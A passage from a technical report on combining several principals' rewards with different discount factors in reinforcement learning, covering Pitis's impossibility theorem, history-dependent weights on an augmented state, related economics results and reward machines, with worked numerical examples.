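Letting the aggregate discount factor vary from state to state does not avoid the contradiction, although it worked for the agent on the cliff, whose three paths needed different factors. The theorem already allows this variation. The aggregate factor in the proof is $\gamma_\Sigma(s,a)$, which can differ between a full bay and a depleted one and can change with the quota. The contradiction arises within a single state and action, where the factor can take only one value.

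In the Bellman equation that Pitis derived from time consistency, the same discount factor applies to every later plan. Using 0.9 for lotteries that matter to the council and 0.5 for lotteries that matter to the owner would make the factor depend on what the manager does *later*, which a Markovian discount factor cannot do. The factor may exceed 1, so the 1.1 in the table is allowed by itself, but the −0.7 is not, because a negative factor reverses every ranking.

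A compromise such as 0.7 does no better, and the simplest way to see this is to leave the bay and look at a single prize. Suppose both principals value the prize at 1 if it comes immediately, one discounts at 0.5 per step and the other at 0.9, and they face these two options:

- a 22.5% chance of the prize now and a 50% chance of it in two steps, otherwise nothing;
- a 70% chance of the prize in one step, otherwise nothing.

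The impatient principal values both options at 0.35, and the patient one values both at 0.63. By Pareto indifference, the agent must be indifferent as well. An agent with a discount factor of 0.7 is not, because it values the options at 0.47 and 0.49. An agent with discount factor $\gamma$ is indifferent only if $0.225 + 0.5\gamma^2 = 0.7\gamma$. The only solutions are 0.5 and 0.9, which are the principals' own discount factors, so the agent must use one of them.

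*Monotone additive statistics* (2021), a paper in economic theory, contains a general theorem about choices of this kind. A group chooses among prizes that arrive at uncertain times, and its members agree on how good each prize is but differ in patience. If the group's preference respects every unanimous preference and has the standard form, a utility for the prize times an expected discount with one constant rate, it must match one member's preference. The theorem requires a rich enough set of options. If every prize arrives on a known date, any rate between the lowest and the highest in the group respects unanimity, because when the most patient and the least patient member both prefer the later prize, so does anyone in between. When dates are uncertain, a rate that no member holds can violate unanimity, as the two options above illustrate.

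The group can avoid copying one member if it gives up the independence condition. For each uncertain delay, it can find the certain delay that each member considers equally good, then take a weighted average of these. The resulting preference respects unanimity, and postponing both options equally never changes its ranking. But *Monotone additive statistics* proves that it violates independence whenever two members with different rates have nonzero weight, so an agent that followed it would not be maximising an expected value. This is a serious drawback for reinforcement learning, because the standard methods maximise an expected value.

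### Where one Markovian reward is enough

If all principals share a discount factor, the two expansions in the proof agree and the sum of values has an ordinary Bellman equation:

$$\sum_i w_i V_i(s,a\Pi) = \sum_i w_i R_i(s,a) + \gamma(s,a)\sum_i w_i V_i(T(s,a),\Pi).$$

When all principals share a discount factor, the weighted sum of their rewards is itself a Markovian reward, and the agent can use it with that factor. The factor may vary with the state and action as long as it varies in the same way for everyone. Having more principals therefore does not in itself cause the difficulty. Bahmani and colleagues merge all principals who have equal discount factors into one by adding their rewards, so a hundred villagers with only two discount factors among them can be treated as two principals. *The aggregation of preferences* (2011) gives a similar condition in economics. It shows that social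 preferences are stationary only if all individuals have the same constant discount rate, where stationary means that postponing two options equally never changes their ranking.

Even when all principals share a discount factor, a Markovian reward cannot express every way of combining their objectives. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied agents with several rewards and one discount factor, and asked when a single Markovian reward ranks all policies in the same order as a given combined objective. They proved that if one does, some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. That excludes objectives such as "maximise the return of whichever principal is worst off", unless the same principal is worst off under every policy. Suppose an agent can give a unit of reward to either of two principals at each step. To help the one who is behind, it needs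 to know who has received more so far. Such objectives are a separate reason why a Markovian reward may fail. They play no part in Pitis's impossibility proof, because Pareto indifference and the four conditions exclude them from the start.

Giving one principal zero weight also removes the contradiction. If $w_2 = 0$, the equation that forced $\gamma_\Sigma = \gamma_2$ becomes $0 = 0$, and the owner's reward and discount factor are enough.

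The last exception is when the principals never conflict. Suppose the council's values for the three plans were 3, −3 and 0, three times the owner's. Then the two would agree about every lottery over later plans, and both sums in the table would be multiples of the owner's value, 3.2 times that value this year and 4 times next year. An aggregate factor of 0.8 would fit every row. It is closer to the council's 0.9 than to the owner's 0.5 because the council has more at stake.

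Agreement on how to rank the plans would not prevent the reversal. Suppose the council values free fishing at 1, closure at −3 and the present quota at 0. The owner and council then both rank free fishing first, the present quota second and closure last, but they still disagree about how much risk of closure is acceptable. A lottery with a 68% chance of free fishing and a 32% chance of closure is worth 0.36 to the owner and −0.28 to the council. The sum is −0.072 when judged this year and 0.08 when judged next year, so the manager reverses the decision again.

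### Arbitrary principals and particular problems

The theorem is about arbitrary principals, so its proof can use principals chosen for the purpose. It rules out a general recipe for turning any set of principals into a consistent agent with a Markovian reward. It doesn't show that a Markovian reward fails for every set of principals with different discount factors. One may still work for a designer with one fishery, one owner and one council.

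The kind of conflict that Pitis picks is convenient for the proof but not necessary. Take a state and action at which the two discount factors differ, and plot every later plan as a point, with its value to the owner on one axis and its value to the council on the other. If three of the points do not lie on a straight line, some pair of lotteries over those plans differs in value only for the owner, and another pair differs only for the council. As long as neither weight is zero, the aggregate discount factor must then equal both the owner's and the council's, which is impossible because they differ. A Markovian reward can therefore work only if all the points lie on one line.

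Both examples from the start of the report fail this test. Always playing, always working, and playing once before working have the values (1, 0), (0, 3) and (0.5, 2.7), but the line through the first two points passes through (0.5, 1.5). In the hotel example that Bahmani and colleagues describe, Alice and Bob receive identical payments but rank the options differently because their discount factors differ. Expanding at once, after a year or never gives the points (11, 2), (10.33, 3.67) and (9, 4.5), which are not on a line either.

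If the points do lie on a line, a single factor may fit, but it must be positive. Suppose each gain to the owner is an equal loss to the council. With a weight of 1 for the owner and 2 for the council, the factor is 1.3, which the theorem's framework allows. With equal weights, the manager is indifferent between all plans next year but not this year, and no factor can account for that. Two options always lie on a line, yet Constantine and Patience, who had only the choice between 10 units and 15 units a day later, reversed their ranking as the day approached. The points are most likely to lie on a line where little remains to be decided, but a Markovian reward requires them to do so at every state and action where the principals' discount factors differ, which is very unlikely in a problem with many possible futures.

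The theorem requires the reward to rank *all* prospects correctly, but a designer may care only about the best policy. Skalse and Abate observe that every deterministic stationary policy is optimal under some Markovian reward, such as one that gives 1 for each action the policy prescribes and 0 for any other. So whenever the best plan for the principals together is stationary, some Markovian reward leads to it, even if their discount factors differ. This happens, for example, when every principal favors the same action in each state. It also happens in the play-and-work example if play has a weight of 0.5, because working forever is then the best plan and a reward for work alone produces it.

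As in the cliff example, such a reward can still rank the other plans wrongly. With that weight, working once and then playing forever has a combined value of 0.55 for the two objectives, while playing once, working once and then playing forever has a combined value of 0.645. Under a reward of 0.3 for work and 0 for play, discounted at 0.9, their values are 0.30 and 0.27, so the worse plan ranks higher. Skalse and Abate require a reward to match the whole ranking because training in complex environments often involves choosing among imperfect policies.

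## The assumption that preferences ignore the past

Read literally, Pitis's theorem means that no combined preference can satisfy the axioms, whatever kind of reward represents it. A history-dependent reward can therefore help only if the theorem relies on another premise that a designer can drop. Pitis admits that this premise is hard to find, because no axiom mentions the Markov property and no step of the proof explicitly uses it. The premise lies in the prospects that the axioms compare.

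A prospect contains no record of what came before. When Pitis's designer compares a full bay with a depleted one from behind the veil of ignorance, an imaginary starting point precedes both, so strictly speaking the designer ranks "start, then full bay" against "start, then depleted bay". Applying that ranking to a manager who has run the bay for ten years requires dropping the starting point and assuming that the ten years of quotas make no difference. Pitis calls this assumption *Markov preference*. The time-consistency axiom also depends on it, because the axiom uses a ranking of policies from the next state on that ignores the present state and action.

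This assumption lets the impossibility proof use the same weights before and after an action and cancel them from both sides of its equations. If the agent may have a separate preference for each history, the weights before and after the action can differ, so they no longer cancel and the contradiction disappears. The manager can then let the owner's weight fall relative to the council's as the years pass.

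Only the combined preference has to change. The owner and the council still rank the future by the stock in the bay, whatever the manager did before. But the designer no longer has a single scale for comparing the combined value of any two prospects regardless of their pasts.

### Consistency, invariance and stationarity

In *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, Millner and Heal (2018) separate three properties that earlier work on group decisions had conflated. Let $h$ be the history so far, $x$ what happens in the present period, and $c$ and $c'$ two possible streams of later outcomes. The value function $V_h$ may depend on the history.

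- **Time consistency.** Today's ranking of tomorrow's options is the ranking the decision-maker will hold tomorrow:
$$V_h(x,c) \ge V_h(x,c') \iff V_{(h,x)}(c) \ge V_{(h,x)}(c').$$
- **Time invariance.** The decision-maker ranks future options, counted from the present, the same way at every date and after every history:
$$V_h(c) \ge V_h(c') \iff V_{(h,x)}(c) \ge V_{(h,x)}(c').$$
- **Stationarity.** Judged at one date, delaying two options equally does not change their ranking:
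$$V_h(x,c) \ge V_h(x,c') \iff V_h(c) \ge V_h(c').$$

The six sides of these formulas contain only three different comparisons, and each property means that two of them agree. If two of the properties hold, all three comparisons agree, so the third property also holds. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, proved this for single dated payments, and Millner and Heal point out that it holds for whole streams.

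For example, two decision-makers, Constantine and Patience, have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. "Today's offer" is a choice between 10 units today and 15 tomorrow, and "tomorrow's offer" is the same choice with both amounts delayed by one day. The table shows which amount each prefers.

| Who decides | Today's offer, judged today | Tomorrow's offer, judged today | Tomorrow's offer, judged tomorrow |
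|---|---|---|---|
| Constantine alone | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Patience alone | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Both, adding their values afresh each day | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Both, keeping the sum they computed on the first day | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Patience today, Constantine tomorrow | 15 | 15 | 10 |

Time consistency means that the last two columns agree, time invariance that the first and last agree, and stationarity that the first two agree. Each person alone has all three properties, but each couple has only one. The couple that computes a new sum each time is time invariant, the couple that keeps its first sum is time consistent, and the couple that takes turns is stationary. Pakhnin (2021), in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, constructs similar cases for a single person whose utility function can change from one date to the next.

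Halevy's experiment tested students for all three properties in the table. The students chose between a payment now and one a week later, then between two payments a week apart that were both still weeks away. When the earlier of the two delayed payments came due, they chose again. More than half of the students were time-consistent, but only three quarters of these had stationary preferences. About half of the inconsistent students also had stationary preferences, so their rankings must have changed with the date. Stationarity is therefore a poor test of whether people keep to their plans.

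It is also hard to see why anyone should want stationarity for its own sake. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes someone whose preferences about wine violate stationarity, but who never disagrees with a future self about whether to have wine on day 10. Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity.

Markov preference makes the combined preference time-invariant, meaning that the same preference applies after every history. Pitis's time-consistency axiom has the same symbol $\succ$ on both sides, with no label for the history. As a statement about one preference at one moment, the axiom is a form of stationarity. It guarantees consistency over time only because the preference is also time-invariant. An agent that serves principals with different discount factors cannot be both time-consistent and time-invariant, so non-Markovian reward keeps time consistency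 and gives up time invariance.

### The earlier theorems in economics

*Consistent updating of social welfare functions* (Hayashi, 2015) divides the premise into two parts. Under *independence of history*, events before a given date do not affect the ranking at that date. Under *independence of time*, the ranking is also the same at every date. A planner whose ranking depends on the date but not on past consumption satisfies the first condition and violates the second.

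In *The aggregation of preferences: can we ignore the past?*, the economist Stéphane Zuber proves that social preferences that respect the Pareto principle, do not depend on history and are time-consistent must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, and that those utilities must be additive. The individuals must have equal discount rates only if the social preferences are also stationary. A planner for people with different discount rates can therefore ignore their past consumption and still be consistent, provided that the planner keeps track of the date.

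Jackson and Yariv exclude this possibility by definition. Their collective utility function $V$ does not vary with date or history. Their definition of time consistency requires stationarity, which means that putting the same consumption in front of two streams never changes which stream $V$ ranks higher. Stationarity guarantees that a group will keep to its plans only if the group uses the same $V$ at every date (invariance). Jackson and Yariv say in a footnote that stationarity and time consistency are similar under invariance. Millner and Heal reply that the claim of inevitable inconsistency depends entirely on this condition. A group that takes account of two discount factors cannot be stationary, so it must lack either consistency or invariance. Because Jackson and Yariv assume invariance, they conclude that the group must be inconsistent.

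Jackson and Yariv's result is strong as a theorem about stationarity, because it covers every smooth way of combining people's utilities that respects unanimity. It shows that the collective discount factor must equal one person's discount factor. For example, say one person has a discount factor of 0, another has a factor of 1, and a planner uses the average, 0.5. All three compare a stream of 100 units in each of three periods with a stream of 101, 94 and 106. The first person counts only the first period and prefers the second stream, 101 to 100. The other person adds up all three periods and also prefers the second stream, 301 to 300. The planner values the streams at 175 and 174.5 and chooses the first, although both people prefer the second. The example needs three periods. Jackson and Yariv note that with only two, the average would respect unanimity if everyone had the same utility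 function.

Their laboratory experiment, in which almost no planner was consistent by their definition, needs a similar correction. Millner and Heal observe that the planners made each choice once and never reconsidered it after a period had passed. The experiment is good evidence that the planners' preferences were not stationary, but it did not test whether they would have abandoned their plans. Millner and Heal also cite a study of household spending by Adams and colleagues, who rejected the model with one discount factor and fixed weights. In the same data, they found considerable support for a model in which household members have different discount factors and the household keeps to its plans by letting the weights change.

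Millner and Heal prove that a weighted sum over people with different discount factors can be consistent or invariant, but not both. Fixed weights make it invariant, while consistency requires the weights to shift towards more patient people. We cannot tell from the individuals' own choices which property the group should have, since the preferences of a person with a single discount factor have both.

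Pitis adds a world that responds to the agent's actions, in which the discount factors may vary with the state and action. The number of years that have passed is then not always enough to determine the weights. Suppose the owner discounts more heavily in years when the bay is closed. Two managers who have each served for ten years may then need different weights because one of them closed the bay more often. The combined preference therefore has to depend on the history, whereas with constant discount factors it needs to depend only on the date.

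Pitis also starts with less structure, deriving discounting from rankings of lotteries over policies, whereas Jackson and Yariv assume that each person has a discounted utility function. This derivation requires the designer to accept the independence condition for choices under risk, which theorems about streams that involve no risk do not need.

### Discounting from a fixed start date

The calendar can keep even a single agent consistent. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, study an agent with one stream of rewards and a discount schedule that may change as the agent gets older. Write $d^k_t$ for the weight that the agent at step $k$ gives to a reward at step $t$. They prove that the agent never changes its plans, in any environment, exactly when its later schedules are all rescaled copies of the first:

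$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad\text{for all } t \ge k,$$

where $\alpha_k$ is a positive number that may depend on $k$ but not on $t$.

Multiplying all the weights by a common factor does not change which plan is best, so an agent whose weights change only in this way as it ages is consistent. The converse also holds. When an agent chooses between a reward at one step and a different reward at a later step, the amounts can be set so that it is indifferent at the start. A consistent agent must still be indifferent when it is older, so the ratio between the two weights must not have changed. This is true for every pair of steps, so all the weights must stay in the same proportions.

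Most models use a *sliding* schedule, in which the weight depends only on the delay from the present. If $f(k)$ is the weight for a delay of $k$ steps, then one step later the reward that had weight $f(1)$ has weight $f(0)$, and the reward that had $f(2)$ has $f(1)$. The ratio of their weights stays the same only if $f(1)/f(0) = f(2)/f(1)$, and so on for longer delays. Each step of delay must therefore multiply the weight by the same number, which is geometric discounting. The economist Robert Strotz reached this conclusion in 1955. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem shows that it depends on the schedule sliding, because a schedule with a fixed start date can have any shape and still keep the ratios the same.

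In their example, an agent can collect a reward only once, at any step. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on.

- An agent that always looks two steps ahead, counting the present one, sees that the next reward is larger and waits. It does the same at every step and never collects anything.
- An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 collects at the third step, where the discounted reward is highest (0.6075, against 0.6 at the second step and 0.583 at the fourth).
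- An agent that gives full weight to every reward up to step ten and none to later ones collects at step ten. Its discounting isn't geometric, but its plan never changes.

The agent with the two-step horizon would do better if it foresaw its own behavior, although foresight did not help in the Procrastinator's Peril. If the agent expects to collect at the next step, it waits, and if it expects to wait at that step, it collects now. It therefore gets either 1/2 at the first step or 2/3 at the second, but the problem does not determine which. Lattimore and Hutter count this ambiguity as another reason to use a consistent schedule.

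Constantine and Patience fit this framework because they share every payment. Together they act like one agent that gives a payment after $t$ days the weight $0.5^t + 0.8^t$. The weights begin 2, 1.3, 0.89 and 0.637. The ratios between successive weights differ (0.65, 0.685 and 0.716), so the schedule is not geometric. If they restart the schedule each day, they take the 10 every day. If they fix its start to the first day, then on the second day they still prefer to wait, as they had planned. When the principals have different rewards, as in the play-and-work example, the agent needs a separate schedule for each and must start them all on the same date.

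Small departures from a consistent schedule, such as rounding errors in a discount factor, do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter show that the loss, judged from the start, is at most about the sum of the differences between the schedules that the agent uses at successive steps. The agent in the Procrastinator's Peril makes a much larger change because it restarts the whole discounted sum at every step.

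### Was the state described too coarsely?

A reader who knows Markov decision processes may object that the theorem's "impossibility" is only a modelling error. The state is supposed to contain everything that matters for the decision. If the best action depends on the date or on past quotas, the objection goes, then the designer left something out of the state and should add it.

The objection is right that the theorem does not show that a Markovian reward fails for every possible description of the state, and Pitis's own remedy is to add information to the state. But it is wrong about why that information is missing. Ordinarily, a state is too coarse because the designer has overlooked something that affects the transitions or somebody's reward, such as last year's catch when a bonus depends on it. In Pitis's setting, the transitions and each principal's reward are already Markovian, but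 a state that is sufficient for each principal separately can stop being sufficient when the designer combines their preferences.

The Procrastinator's Peril shows this. Suppose one agent has already played once, and a second agent starts today with the same two objectives and the same weights. Both face the same single state, with the same actions and rewards. The first should now work, while the second should play. Their choices should differ because they began combining the two objectives at different times, which no measurement of their surroundings could reveal.

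A designer can record the start date in the state, but neither objective gives a reason to do so, because the date affects neither what happens next nor the value of what happens under either objective. It matters only because the agent has to trade one objective off against the other consistently, and how much it should affect that trade-off is a question about fairness between the principals. One could object that the start date is a fact like any other, so the state should have included it from the beginning. That objection is poor guidance if it leads designers to look for a hidden feature of the environment, since better sensors or a more accurate model of the bay would not show the manager how much weight the owner should still have.

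## Adding each principal's accumulated weight to the state

The fishery manager needs to know how much weight to give the owner and the council now, given the actions it has already taken. Pitis shows that the manager can calculate this from the starting weights and the principals' own discount factors. Each time the manager acts, it multiplies each principal's weight by that principal's discount factor for the step.

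Theorem 5 of the 2023 paper is the counterpart of the impossibility theorem. It allows a separate combined preference for each history, which ranks only what the agent might do after that history. Pitis proves that such preferences can satisfy all the axioms whenever the principals' own preferences satisfy time consistency and the four conditions for choice under risk.

### How the weights change

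The proof repeats the two expansions from the impossibility proof, except that the weights before and after an action may now differ. Write $w_i(s)$ for the weight of principal $i$ before the action and $w_i(sa)$ for the weight after it. As before, $V_i(\Pi_\beta)$ is the value to principal $i$ of the mixed policy from the next step on, and the alternative $\Lambda$ is worth 0 to both principals. Splitting today's combined value into the principals' values first gives

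$$w_1(s)\gamma_1 V_1(\Pi_\beta) + w_2(s)\gamma_2 V_2(\Pi_\beta).$$

Applying the agent's own Bellman equation first gives

$$\gamma_\Sigma\left[w_1(sa) V_1(\Pi_\beta) + w_2(sa) V_2(\Pi_\beta)\right].$$

The two expressions must be equal for every mixture. At the mixture that leaves principal 1 indifferent, only the terms for principal 2 remain, and the other way round. So for each principal,

$$w_i(s)\,\gamma_i(s,a) = w_i(sa)\,\gamma_\Sigma(s,a).$$

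The weights no longer cancel as they did in the impossibility proof. Instead, the equation determines how they must change. Dividing the equation for principal 2 by the one for principal 1 removes $\gamma_\Sigma$:

$$\frac{w_2(sa)}{w_1(sa)} = \frac{\gamma_2(s,a)}{\gamma_1(s,a)}\cdot\frac{w_2(s)}{w_1(s)}.$$

Only this ratio matters for decisions, so the simplest choice is $w_i(sa) = w_i(s)\gamma_i(s,a)$, repeated at every step.

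Adding the accumulated weights to the state removes the reversal in the fishery, where this year the manager rejects a lottery with a 90% chance of free fishing but next year prefers it. If the weights fall to 0.5 and 0.9 instead of returning to 1, next year's sum is 0.5(0.8) + 0.9(−0.6) = −0.14, the same as this year's, and the manager keeps the quota.

The new weights do not depend on which state follows the action. A bad year for the cod doesn't by itself shift weight from the owner to the council, although it may lead to states where their discount factors are different. Since every discount factor is positive, no principal's weight ever reaches zero.

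Millner and Heal found the same rule for people with constant discount factors. They scale the weights to add up to 1, so that after $t$ steps

$$w_i(t) = \frac{w_i\,\gamma_i^{\,t}}{\sum_j w_j\,\gamma_j^{\,t}}.$$

They also prove that no other weights make a weighted sum over such people time-consistent. For Constantine and Patience, who discount at 0.5 and 0.8, equal weights on the first day become 0.38 and 0.62 on the second and 0.28 and 0.72 on the third. With the second day's weights, waiting for the 15 units is worth 10.27, which is more than the 10 they could take immediately, so the couple sticks to its plan.

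Millner and Heal show that fixed weights can describe the couple's preferences if each person's welfare is a lifetime total counted from the first day. By the third day, what is still to come makes up only a small part of Constantine's total, because his own discount factor has shrunk it. When the couple counts only the future, this shrinkage appears as a falling weight on Constantine, so it may look as if the couple cares less about him every day.

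### An ordinary reward on a larger state

Pitis turns the rule into a Markov decision process by adding one number per principal to the state. The *augmented state* is $(s, y_1, \dots, y_n)$, where $y_i$ is the accumulated weight factor of principal $i$. The new process works as follows:

- Every factor $y_i$ starts at 1.
- In state $s$, action $a$ earns the reward $\sum_i w_i\, y_i\, R_i(s,a)$, where the $w_i$ are the starting weights.
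- The original state then changes with the same probabilities as before, and each $y_i$ becomes $y_i\,\gamma_i(s,a)/\gamma_\Sigma(s,a)$.
- The agent discounts the next step by $\gamma_\Sigma(s,a)$.

The combined reward depends only on the augmented state and the action, so it is Markovian in the augmented state. It is still non-Markovian in the original state, because the same action in the same bay earns different rewards after different histories.

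The return in this process equals the weighted sum of the principals' own returns. To see why, follow one sequence of states and actions. By step $t$, the agent has discounted by the product of all the aggregate discount factors so far. Multiplying this by $y_i$ gives

$$\prod_{k<t}\gamma_\Sigma(s_k,a_k)\;\cdot\;\prod_{k<t}\frac{\gamma_i(s_k,a_k)}{\gamma_\Sigma(s_k,a_k)} \;=\; \prod_{k<t}\gamma_i(s_k,a_k).$$

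Every $\gamma_\Sigma$ cancels, and what remains is the discount that principal $i$ would have applied. Adding up the rewards over all steps therefore gives

$$\sum_t \Big[\prod_{k<t}\gamma_\Sigma(s_k,a_k)\Big]\sum_i w_i\, y_{i,t}\, R_i(s_t,a_t) \;=\; \sum_i w_i \sum_t \Big[\prod_{k<t}\gamma_i(s_k,a_k)\Big] R_i(s_t,a_t).$$

The right-hand side is the weighted sum of the principals' discounted returns. Exchanging the order of the sums is valid if the rewards are bounded and the principals' discount factors stay below some number less than 1. The equality holds for every sequence, so it also holds for expected values. The agent therefore maximises the sum that Harsanyi's theorem requires, and it is time-consistent because its value function satisfies an ordinary Bellman equation on the augmented state.

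### The procrastinator keeps the plan

In the Procrastinator's Peril, the agent starts with a weight of 1 for each objective. If $\gamma_\Sigma$ is 1, the factors are simply powers of 0.5 and 0.9:

| Steps taken | Weight of play | Weight of work | Reward for playing | Reward for working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.250 | 0.270 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.125 | 0.243 |
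| 3 | 0.125 | 0.729 | 0.063 | 0.219 |

After one step of play, working from now on is worth 0.9(3) = 2.70, and playing once more before working is worth 0.5(0.5) + 0.9(0.9)(3) = 2.68, so the agent starts to work. At the beginning, the same two plans were worth 3.20 and 3.18. Both values have fallen by the 0.50 the agent has already collected, so their order is the same.

In this example, the agent only needs to count steps, although Pitis concludes that it must keep track of past play. The weights fall by the same amount whether the agent plays or works. If it worked at the first step by mistake, it would not play at the second to make up for it, because by then a step of play is worth less than a step of work.

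### How much the agent has to remember

When every principal's discount factor is constant, the agent only needs to track the number of steps taken in addition to the state, however many principals there are. If $\gamma_\Sigma$ is constant too, principal $i$'s accumulated factor after $t$ steps is $(\gamma_i/\gamma_\Sigma)^t$, which the agent can compute from $t$. It then follows a *counting policy*, which chooses actions based on the current state and the number of steps taken. (Operations research calls this a "Markov policy".) Bahmani and colleagues prove that some deterministic counting policy achieves the highest possible sum of the principals' values.

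Adding a clock to the state is not enough when discount factors vary with the state and action. Suppose the owner discounts at 0.5 in years when the bay is open and 0.4 in years when it is closed, while the council always discounts at 0.9. After ten open years, the owner's weight is 0.0028 of the council's. If the manager instead closes the bay in five of those ten years, the owner's weight is 0.0009 of the council's, about a third as much.

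The manager still needs only one number, the ratio of the two weights. With $n$ principals, the agent needs $n-1$ ratios, because scaling all the weights equally doesn't change its decisions. This is one fewer than the number of factors in Pitis's construction. Principals who always share a discount factor also share a weight factor, so they count as one.

Storing the whole history would also work, but Pitis points out that the number of states could then grow like $(|\mathcal S|+|\mathcal A|)^H$, where $H$ is the length of the history and $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With ten stock levels, five quotas and a history of length ten, that is more than 500 billion states. Most of this information is useless for weighing the principals. In the example above, the order in which the factors are multiplied doesn't affect the ratio, so only the number of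 closed years matters, and after ten years there are only eleven possible ratios.

The ratios can still take infinitely many values if the process never ends, so an agent computing a policy has to either cut off the count at some point or approximate.

### Reward machines

A *reward machine* is another standard way to give a reinforcement learning agent the memory that a non-Markovian reward requires. It is a small automaton that runs alongside the environment. It changes state when certain events happen, and its state determines which rewards the agent gets. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) gives the example of a miner who must find equipment, then find ore, and then bring the ore to market. The machine moves to a new state at each stage and gives a reward at the market of 1 for gold or 1.1 for platinum. The reward depends on the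 order of events, but it is Markovian once the agent's state includes the machine's state.

A reward machine applies the same idea as the augmented state, with a different kind of memory. It has a fixed number of states, which suits a task with a fixed number of stages, but accumulated weights change at every step without end. *Reward Machines* (2020) notes, for example, that these machines cannot in general count how often an agent has reached a state. For the same reason, they cannot keep a clock that runs forever.

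A small machine may still be enough to find the best policy. In the Procrastinator's Peril, with a discount factor of 0.9, two states are enough. In the first state, play earns 0.5 and work earns 0.3. After one step the machine moves permanently to the second state, where play earns 0.278 and work still earns 0.3. The best policy is to play once and then work forever, which has the correct value of 3.20.

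But the machine ranks other plans incorrectly because it stops reducing the weight of play after the first step. It assigns 3.180 to "play twice, then work" and 3.182 to "play, work, play, then work", but the correct values are 3.18 and 3.08. This matters only if the agent may have to choose among imperfect policies.

Several extensions add the missing memory. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) equips the machine with counters, one of which could serve as the clock. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) adds variables. It notes that an ordinary reward machine can handle a counting task for any one fixed number, but may need very many states to cover a large range of numbers.

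*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) describes the closest match to accumulated weights, a monitor with registers that hold real numbers and change as the agent moves. These registers record how fully the agent has satisfied a logical formula, for instance by keeping the highest or lowest value seen so far. To carry the principals' weights, a register would instead multiply its content by a discount factor at each step. The policy would also need access to the registers' contents, because the best action depends on the ratio of the weights. The paper's formal product would not be enough here, since it pairs the environment's state with the monitor's state but leaves out the registers' contents.

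To decide what these machines should remember, a designer must first write down a history-dependent task or let the agent infer one from the rewards it receives. When several principals with Markovian rewards share an agent, nobody has such a task in mind, and the rule for what to remember comes from the principals' discount factors.

### Choosing the aggregate discount factor

Theorem 5 allows $\gamma_\Sigma$ to be any positive number for each state and action, as long as the weights change to match. Because of the cancellation above, the value of every plan from the start is the weighted sum of the principals' returns, which does not depend on $\gamma_\Sigma$. After some history, changing $\gamma_\Sigma$ multiplies the value of every continuation by the same positive number, so the agent still makes the same choices.

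This also explains why a compromise discount factor can work now when it failed before. The two principals in the earlier example, with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, were both indifferent between two chances of a prize, but an agent with a constant factor of 0.7 was not. If the agent instead starts with a weight of one half on each principal and keeps the weights adding up to 1, its factor is 0.7 for the first step and 0.757 for the second. A two-step delay then multiplies the prize by 0.53, the average of 0.25 and 0.81, and both options are worth 0.49 to the agent.

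The choice of $\gamma_\Sigma$ affects the size of the numbers. The table compares four choices for the Procrastinator's Peril. Both starting weights are 1, except in the third row, where both are 0.5. In every row the agent plays once and then works.

| Rule for $\gamma_\Sigma$ | First factor | Weights after 1 step (play, work) | Weights after 10 steps (play, work) | Best value at the start | Best value one step later |
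|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 0.50, 0.90 | 0.001, 0.349 | 3.20 | 2.70 |
| Largest individual factor | 0.9 | 0.56, 1 | 0.003, 1 | 3.20 | 3.00 |
| Weights add up to 1 | 0.7 | 0.36, 0.64 | 0.003, 0.997 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| Smallest individual factor | 0.5 | 1, 1.80 | 1, 357 | 3.20 | 5.40 |

With a factor of 1, all the rewards shrink toward zero over time, while the smallest individual factor makes the reward for work grow without limit. The discounted return is finite in both cases, but extremely small or large rewards are awkward for a program to store or learn from.

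In the last two columns, the agent is better off at the start under the first two rules and one step later under the other two. The agent never has to compare these two points, because it can only choose between continuations of its current history. But suppose a company has managed one bay for ten years and another since last week, both for the same owner and council, and has one patrol boat to assign. To add up the boat's benefits in the two bays, the company needs a common scale for the two histories, and the choice of $\gamma_\Sigma$ sets that scale.

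Pitis suggests taking the largest individual discount factor or making the weights add up to 1. Another option is to go back behind the veil of ignorance and rank prospects together with their histories, which would fix the scale directly. Pitis calls the choice a normative question, leaves it unanswered, and warns against accepting a solution just because it seems to work.

Taking the largest individual discount factor as $\gamma_\Sigma$ is practical because no $y_i$ ever rises above 1 and $\gamma_\Sigma$ depends only on the original state and action. But the most patient principal alone then determines the scale, even if its starting weight is only 0.001. The scale can also drift for no apparent reason. Suppose the owner and the council discount at 0.5 and 0.9 in one state and at 0.9 and 0.5 in another. After one visit to each state, both $y_i$ have shrunk to 0.56, even though the ratio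 of the principals' weights is back where it started and the agent ranks all future plans as it did at first.

Making the weights add up to 1 prevents this drift. If all the weights are positive, $\gamma_\Sigma$ is then the average of the individual discount factors, weighted by the current weights, so it moves towards the most patient principal's factor when the discount factors are constant. However, the weights depend on the units of each principal's values. For example, doubling all the numbers for play halves its weight. The starting weights then become one third and two thirds after normalization, and the first factor becomes 0.77 instead of 0.7, although no preference has changed. Normalizing is therefore meaningful only if the designer already has a common scale for the principals' values. Using the largest individual factor requires no such scale, so it is the safer default when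 only the agent's own choices matter.

### Principals who expect different things

Weights also have to shift when principals disagree about what will happen. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) imagines that Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure that it will see a green one. Neither cares about the color. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9(30) = 27, compared with 20 if it always splits the cake in half.

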